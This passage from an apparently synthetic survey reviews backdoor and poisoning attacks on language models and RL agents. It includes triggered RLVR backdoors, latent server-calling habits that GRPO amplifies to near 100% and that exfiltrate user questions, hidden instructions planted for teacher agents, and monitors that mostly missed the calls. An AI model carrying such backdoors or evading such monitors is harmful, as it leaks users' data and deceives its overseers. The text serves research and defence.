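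Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned items, or about 2%, to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 items. The table shows the results for mathematics. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils when the trigger is present.

| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
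| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Poisoning barely changed the models' maths scores, or their safety when the trigger was absent. Results for science and programming were similar. Across the three subjects, the attack's success rate averages 14% before any training and 69% after poisoned training, a rise of 55 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say that the trigger raises the rate of harmful answers by an average of 73%, which doesn't match their own figures.

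Guo and colleagues also planted a backdoor by SFT, using 200 poisoned examples. On familiar kinds of request, it succeeded 79% of the time, against 69% for the RLVR backdoor. On unfamiliar kinds, such as harmful tasks for agents, the RLVR backdoor succeeded 82% of the time and the SFT backdoor 39%. One backdoor defence cut the SFT backdoor's success rate to 24% but left the RLVR backdoor's at 61%. They think that SFT teaches a model to memorise particular answers, while reinforcement learning changes how it decides.

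The trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could spot more easily than a single word. The instructions also make some unpoisoned models more likely to fulfil harmful requests. On one benchmark, an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 18% with it, so poisoning accounts for only part of the 59% it fulfilled after poisoning. The method can only make models fulfil harmful requests, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

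### One reward for the whole answer

A checker usually scores only the result, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the answer. Anything that regularly accompanies a correct result therefore becomes more likely, whether or not it helped produce it.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) attacks decentralised training, in which several participants write answers, share them and each update their own copy of the model. The attacker shares correct answers with something extra added, such as an irrelevant phrase or, in programming tasks, a call to a software library the attacker controls. The honest participants calculate the rewards themselves, find that the answers are correct and learn the extra material along with the solution.

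When the attacker supplied a quarter of the answers, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the phrase after about 40 rounds of training. Just over half contained the library call. Two defences, one that checks how probable each token is under the model and one that uses another language model as a judge, stopped every attack except needlessly long answers. The attacker has to take part in the training, and a developer who trains on trusted machines has no untrusted participants.

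### A planted habit that grows

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied what happens when a model that already has a weak tendency to misbehave is trained with clean reinforcement learning. Their attacker poisons the supervised fine-tuning data so that the model learns to send the user's question to a server the attacker runs and use the reply. The attacker sees every question sent to the server.

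The victim models were the open-weight Qwen3-8B and the closed-weight Claude Haiku 4.5. After SFT, they called the server on 0% to 0.2% of prompts, so a developer testing them would probably have noticed nothing. Lai and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on ordinary questions in mathematics, science, medicine and databases. The prompts did not mention the server or list the available tools.

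Qwen3-8B made no calls during the first 144 training steps, according to the paper. Its call rate then rose sharply to nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 began calling around step 40 and reached about 98%, but three repeat runs with it reached 40% to 65%, so the effect varies a lot between runs. On questions from two datasets that neither model had trained on, the call rate was about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The behavior carried over better when training covered a wider range of questions.

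The attacker can also tie the behavior to a trigger, a phrase that appears in some of the training questions. On held-out questions, Qwen3-8B's call rate rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 made calls on about 73% of prompts with the trigger and about 7% without it, so its backdoor was less selective. For Qwen3-8B, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough with a trigger, compared with about 3,000 without one.

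### Why reward reinforces the habit

The server gives correct answers, so calling it is the best way to earn the reward. Suppose the model tries a question four times. It answers correctly on the one attempt that calls the server and on one of the three that don't. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The call has an advantage of 1, while the unaided attempts average −0.33. GRPO therefore makes calls more likely, so the next group contains more of them and training reinforces calling further. This growth stops when nearly every attempt calls the server, because the attempts then earn almost the same reward.

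In one run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the call rate rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the server, but to a developer who watched only the reward, training would have seemed to be going unusually well.

Lai and colleagues also compared the average advantage of answers with and without a call. A gap opened around step 80, well before the call rate rose, and they take this as evidence that the advantage causes the rise. However, they can't have measured an advantage for calls at step 80 if the model made no calls until step 144. The two figures may come from different runs, or the call rate may have been too low to register. A more direct test would be to train with a server that gives wrong answers, since the model should then learn to call it less often.

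The server's task was easy in these experiments because it held the correct answer to every question used in training and testing, and had a stronger language model as a backup for questions worded differently. A real attacker would have to guess which public datasets the developer used, and would gain less on private questions or against a victim as good as the backup model.

### When the habit doesn't grow

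Lai and colleagues repeated the same 600 steps of GRPO on a version of Qwen3-8B whose SFT data contained less poison, and the habit did not grow. GRPO can compare only the answers that the model writes. At a call rate of 0.2%, 64 attempts per step produce about one call every eight steps. If the rate is much lower, there may be no calls to reinforce. The threshold is unclear because the paper gives the poisoning rate in the failed run as 2% but elsewhere puts the poisoned share of the SFT data below 1%.

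Training strengthens a planted behaviour only if the behaviour also earns more reward than the alternatives. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a triggered agent leaks the user's data, which neither helps nor hurts its task. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks in which the trigger never appeared. The agent's task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed almost unchanged at 99.7%, because the reward did not favour keeping or losing the backdoor. Lai and colleagues expect training to suppress a behaviour that lowers the reward.

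### Planting opinions and refusing to

Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to the answer it returned, with an instruction for the model to repeat it. The advertisement did not affect the checker's score, but GRPO reinforced it because it was in the same answer as the correct solution. On 103 held-out questions about printers, Qwen3-8B's mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of the brand it had previously preferred fell from 64% to 21%.

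When the server returned insecure program code instead, the share of insecure code in Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 6% to 72%. Lai and colleagues counted only answers written without calling the server, so the model itself had learned to write insecure code. The share stayed at 2% in a copy trained without poisoned supervised fine-tuning data. In a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, it rose from 12% to at most 22%.

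Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the advertisement, replying that the text looked like an attempt to make it promote a product. Lai and colleagues attribute the refusal to the model's safety training, but warn that the same training might not block a subtler bias. The refusal protected the content of the answers, but the model still sent users' questions to the server because it detected nothing suspicious in an ordinary call.

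Automatic checks did little better. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled training answers, none of which contained a call. Claude Haiku, told to look for unauthorised outside requests, flagged 22 answers, of which one was a real call. Its precision was therefore 4.5%, which doesn't measure how many calls it missed. Lai and colleagues think a person looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. They recommend monitoring tool use during training and testing the model again afterwards.

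### The access these attacks need

Lai and colleagues' attacker doesn't touch the questions, rewards or software used in reinforcement learning, but several other things have to be in place:

- The attacker must have poisoned an earlier stage of training.
- The training environment must let the model contact outside servers, and the attacker's server must stay reachable throughout.
- The questions must come from public datasets, so that the server can supply the answers.
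- The SFT data and the reinforcement learning data must partly overlap, so that the planted habit appears in the second stage.

The attacker needs both earlier poisoning and a reachable server, which the paper describes as hard to obtain together in practice. Blocking outside connections would remove the reward for calling the server, but the behavior introduced during supervised fine-tuning would remain.

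*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted before reinforcement learning, by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens, which is still 100 million tokens. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with GRPO. In an agent with 4 billion parameters, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries in 92.7% of cases, a generous measure because one success is enough.

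Boisvert and colleagues show that an attacker can poison supervised fine-tuning data without access to the dataset. Developers often let a strong teacher agent browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller model on the recordings. The attacker puts hidden instructions in a page or tool that the teacher will encounter. In a customer-service test, the smaller model obeyed such instructions 17% of the time before training on the recordings and 100% afterwards.

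The table sets these needs beside those of two attacks on control agents.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access to rewards in the victim's training |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and preference labels | Indirect, through the reward model |
| Guo and colleagues | Training prompts | None to the checker |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Answers shared with other participants | Can calculate rewards but not alter them |
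| Lai and colleagues | SFT examples and the server's replies | None |
| SleeperNets | Recorded observations and rewards | Reads and alters them |
| Daze | Observations and transitions | None |

Daze, the backdoor planted by a malicious simulator, resembles the amplification attack most closely. In both, the rewards are genuine and the attacker makes the planted action the best way to earn them. Daze makes every other action worse, which requires control of the whole simulator. In the amplification attack, the attacker needs to control only the server's responses, which make the planted action better.

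The attacker therefore does have some access to the reinforcement learning stage. The server's replies are observations, so the attacker can write part of what the model observes, starting with the model's first call. The attacker can also read every training question the model sends. SleeperNets needs access to the training records from the start, whereas here the victim gives the attacker access by calling the server.

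Preparation is also easier in one respect, because neither Lai and colleagues' attacker nor Guo and colleagues' attacker needs to interact with the victim's training environment. The first can use public datasets to guess what the training will contain, and the second can test prompts on public models. The attacker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* had to train millions of simulated victims in a copy of the environment.

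## Which assumptions about access are realistic?

A sceptic could accept every experiment described so far and still doubt that the attacks matter outside research. The argument runs as follows:

1. A threat is practical only if someone can get the access it needs.
2. Many attacks that researchers call black-box need interaction access to the victim's training environment, or unlimited trials against a frozen victim.
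3. People who attack deployed systems usually have neither.
4. Published results therefore overstate the practical threat.

Potential attackers include employees, contractors and suppliers, who may have access that no outsider could get. The person who carries out an attack also doesn't have to be the one who prepared it. Pelrine, for example, beat a public KataGo bot after studying games that a program had played against another copy of KataGo.

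Attackers who have the access they need for an adversarial attack may still choose a simpler method. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers weigh costs as any business does and choose the cheapest method that works. Someone who can rewrite a delivery robot's camera images while it drives can probably also make it stop. Computing perturbations is worth the trouble only if the attacker wants something that plain sabotage can't provide, such as a crash that looks like an accident.

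Apruzzese and colleagues warn against assuming that an attack is realistic just because it requires little access. Even if a sophisticated attack works with little access, attackers may never use it when a simple one would achieve the same goal.

### What the label "black-box" leaves out

Xiao and colleagues list twelve attacks in a table that shows whether each one needs the victim's architecture, its parameters or queries to it. Only one attack needs none of the three. It trains a surrogate and transfers the perturbations to the victim. The text says this requires the original training environment, but the table has no column for that, so the attack looks like the least demanding of the twelve.

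Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list access to the training environment among the requirements of attacks they call white-box, a term they use mainly for the attacker's knowledge of the network. Their stronger attack alters the victim's actions and plans several steps ahead by simulating the victim in a copy of the environment. The copy must be in the same state as the original, so the attacker starts both from the same random seed and repeats every action taken so far. This is easy in software but not in a physical environment such as a warehouse, which has no random seed to copy.

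Even the strictest definitions of a black-box attack allow a lot of access. For Zheng and colleagues, a black-box attacker doesn't know the victim's training rewards, so they say the learned attack of 2021 relaxes the black-box assumption, while Yamabe and colleagues class the same attack as black-box. Yet Zheng and colleagues let their own attacker train against the frozen victim for unlimited trials. Inkawhich and colleagues, who developed the snooping attacks, call the assumption of unbounded access to the environment "rather unrealistic".

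In the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They would call an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data "gray-box", though in most reinforcement learning papers this counts as white-box. They call black-box attacks the most practical because these use interfaces that are open for normal use, but the taxonomy doesn't settle which assumptions about access are realistic.

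That reasoning applies to an image-labelling service that an attacker queries a few hundred times, but not to the attacker that Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million steps against a robot with a frozen policy. At 20 decisions per second, a real robot would need more than 11 days of nonstop running to complete those steps.

The sceptic is therefore right about many attacks, but not all. The snooping attacker never runs the environment, and the attacker in Guo and colleagues' work prepares poisoned prompts on public models. The table compares the main attacks by the access they need. Carrying out a poisoning or backdoor attack includes interfering with the victim's training.

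| Attack | Access while preparing | Access while carrying it out | Aim | Usual measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | Victim's parameters | Read and alter observations | Lower the return | Size of each change (ε) |
| FGSM with a surrogate | Interaction access | Read and alter observations | Lower the return | Size of each change |
| Snooping, Inkawhich and colleagues | Read states and, in some versions, actions or rewards | Read and alter observations | Lower the return | Size of each change |
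| Learned attack (2021), Zhang and colleagues | Run the victim in its environment and receive its rewards | Read and alter observations | Lower the return | Size of each change |
| Strategically timed attack, Lin and colleagues | Victim's parameters | Read every observation, alter some | Lower the return | Share of steps attacked |
| Look-ahead attack, Lee and colleagues | Victim's parameters and a copy of its environment | Follow the victim's state, alter its actions | Lower the return | Total change to actions over several steps |
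| Imitation attack, Yamabe and colleagues | Run the victim on false observations; demonstrations | Read and alter observations | Impose a target policy | Size of each change |
| Adversarial policies, Gleave and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues | Unlimited games against the frozen victim | Play against the victim | Make the victim lose | Training steps |
| Cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues | Unlimited games against KataGo, queries to its network | Play against KataGo, query its network | Make KataGo lose | Computing, compared with KataGo's training |
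| Reward poisoning, Xu and Singh | A target policy, which may take interaction access to train | Read states and actions, alter rewards | Impose a target policy | Total change to rewards |
| SleeperNets | None that is specific to the task | Read and alter stored training data, later show the trigger | Force a chosen action | Poisoning rate |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | Write the simulator that the victim will use | Alter states and transitions in training, later show the trigger | Force a chosen action | Poisoning rate |
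| Latent backdoor, Lai and colleagues | Poison the fine-tuning data | Answer the model's calls to a server | Make the model depend on the server | Share of poisoned examples |

None of the measures in the last column includes the cost of getting the access or the time people spend on the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues show how much this can matter with a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but submitted their last entry after 42 days. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days. By the number of queries, the winners' attack cost about half as much, although it probably took more work. (The 42 days overstate the difference, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.)

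### What outsiders can reach

There is little evidence on how often outsiders can reach a reinforcement learning agent's training environment. The closest is *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 271 people who work with AI of all kinds. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, and 7.7% said the same of the model itself. About 4% reported that outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack on a trained model requires. Another 35% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model.

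Query limits matter more for reinforcement learning, where attackers often need a great many trials. About 37% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 1% set a limit above 100,000. An attacker who needs millions of steps would therefore have to find a system without a limit. These figures are a rough guide at best. Grosse and colleagues count a reinforcement learning environment as training data, but the survey doesn't show how often an outsider could build or download a copy of one.

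Deployed systems can also obstruct an attacker who can submit inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The system checks whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether the account behaves like a normal user's, and only then examines the content. The first check blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time. Blocked attackers don't learn which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Methods that estimate a gradient from small differences in the output would work poorly against such a system.

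Laboratory results may not carry over even to services that answer queries. Studies of image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, such attacks work less well against real cloud services, because common mistakes in the research make them look more efficient than they are.

An outsider who wants to attack a warehouse robot may know that it trained in a public simulator such as MuJoCo, but the simulator supplies only the physics. The owner adds a particular robot, a building layout, a task and a reward, all of which may be secret. The transfer tests on Atari games used the same environment for the surrogate and the victim, so they don't show how well an attack would work if the attacker guessed these details wrong.

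Attacks on observations may be harder to carry out than to prepare, although the sceptical argument concentrates on preparation. Xiao and colleagues mark only one of their twelve attacks as physically feasible, a change to the environment's dynamics. The attacks on observations and actions all alter digital signals, and three of them are too slow to run in real time. Even the snooping attacks work only if the eavesdropper can change what the victim receives. A wireless link that lets outsiders replace video frames has a security flaw that its owner should fix regardless of these attacks.

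### Access that owners give away

Some attackers can get access to a model without breaking into a system. The Go program KataGo is public, so anyone with enough computing power can play unlimited games against it. Companies that build on public models are similarly exposed, and 48% of respondents to the survey said they fine-tune models made by others. An attacker can study the original model, though fine-tuning may change the weaknesses found there.

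Developers who fine-tune someone else's model also have to trust whoever trained it, just as they have to trust the providers of simulators and cloud services. Rathbun and colleagues point out that developers of reinforcement learning agents routinely train on both. They call the assumptions behind earlier backdoor attacks unrealistically invasive, whereas a victim installs a malicious simulator voluntarily.

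The difficult part may be getting the victim to install the malicious simulator. Most developers use a few well-known simulators, so an attacker would have to make a new one popular or tamper with an existing one. Tampering is plausible, since the breach at Mercor began with malicious code in a popular open-source library, but nobody has reported a simulator compromised this way to plant a backdoor. A company that writes its own simulator would avoid this risk.

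Attackers can also gain access through training data. Among the survey's respondents who said that outsiders could not access their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources. Grosse and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming too much of this access. In most of the papers they consider, the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data, but few respondents took that share from public sources; most took either less or far more. The criticism applies less to backdoors in reinforcement learning, where poisoning rates are often below 1%. The kind of access is still a difficulty, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets alter an agent's experience as it trains, which an attacker can't do by posting files on a website.

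A system that keeps learning from its users gives each of them some write access, though only to their own ratings. A site can narrow this access further by limiting the number of accounts per person.

The third premise is therefore too general. It fits a private robot trained in a private simulator much better than a published game program, an agent that learns from the public, or a model assembled from other companies' parts.

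### Attacks on deployed systems

Vassilev et al. and Apruzzese et al. looked for attacks on machine learning in real use, and neither group reports a malicious attack on a deployed reinforcement learning agent. The nearest case is Pelrine's win against the public KataGo bot, but he was a researcher demonstrating a weakness.

The attacks Vassilev and colleagues describe were mostly simple. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

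Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training, but they give three examples of it. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal scanning service to make the service misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so they are a better guide to the risks for a recommendation agent than for a robot whose training has finished.

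Apruzzese and colleagues looked for more sophisticated attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held in August 2022, a search for "evasion" found two, and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six. They then examined pages that a commercial phishing detector had flagged as uncertain. They went through about half of the 9,174 pages flagged in one month and picked out 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of company names or left the names out. Anyone could make these changes without computing a gradient.

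The 100 pages came from those the detector was unsure about, so this evidence would miss any page with a perturbation computed well enough to make the detector confidently accept it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell for certain how an attacker made a given page. In a 2023 talk about the paper, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

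The lack of reported attacks on reinforcement learning agents is only weak evidence that the agents are safe. Few agents may have been deployed where an outsider could profit from fooling them, and companies don't have to publish their failures. A well-hidden backdoor would cause no incident until someone used it. The record does suggest that successful real-world attackers tend to use access that any customer or member of the public has.

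### Whether to test against the worst case

Researchers have good reason to study attackers stronger than any they expect to meet, because defences that look effective against weak attackers can fail against stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of such failures, and say that the main purpose of white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. In one study, researchers got past 13 defences by designing a new attack for each. Similarly, some reinforcement learning agents seemed robust until researchers tested them with PA-AD, a stronger attack.

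Secrecy is also an unreliable defence, because a company's parameters may leak or an employee who knows the environment may leave for a competitor. An agent that withstands a white-box attack does not depend on secrecy, so it will still be safe from that attack after a leak.

The sceptic can answer that defences cost money and reduce performance. SA-PPO, for example, lowered the normal return on Ant by about a quarter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this objection for systems that detect intruders on a computer network. Attackers can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it, so most defences against gradient attacks add a lot of overhead for little benefit. Blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, are more practical attacks on these systems. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence can be worth having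 even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

A developer can also assume the strongest access and still miss the most damaging attack. Testing only against gradient attacks would have missed the change in brightness and contrast that Korkmaz tried, which did more harm and took less computation.

Gradient tests are still relevant to attackers who rarely compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could follow much the same procedure with random search in place of the gradient. *Minimalistic Attacks* uses a genetic algorithm to attack Atari agents in a similar way. Without the gradient, the attacker needs more queries, so the protection comes from limiting queries, not from hiding the gradient.

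The sceptic is therefore right about one common reading of the results. A white-box attack that cuts a robot's return to zero shows that the policy is fragile, but it does not show how likely anyone is to exploit this. A company that spent its whole security budget defending against that attack could leave its simulator unchecked or its wireless link unencrypted.

Testing attacks at several levels of access would make the results easier to use. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a study that did this for a system that identifies websites from network traffic. The study began with attackers who didn't know the system existed and gradually gave them more knowledge and power. The weakest attackers failed, which is useful for a defender to know. Inkawhich and colleagues similarly varied which signals an eavesdropper could read. Researchers could do the same for environments by giving the attacker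 first a rough imitation of the victim's simulator, then the right simulator with the wrong reward, and finally an exact copy.
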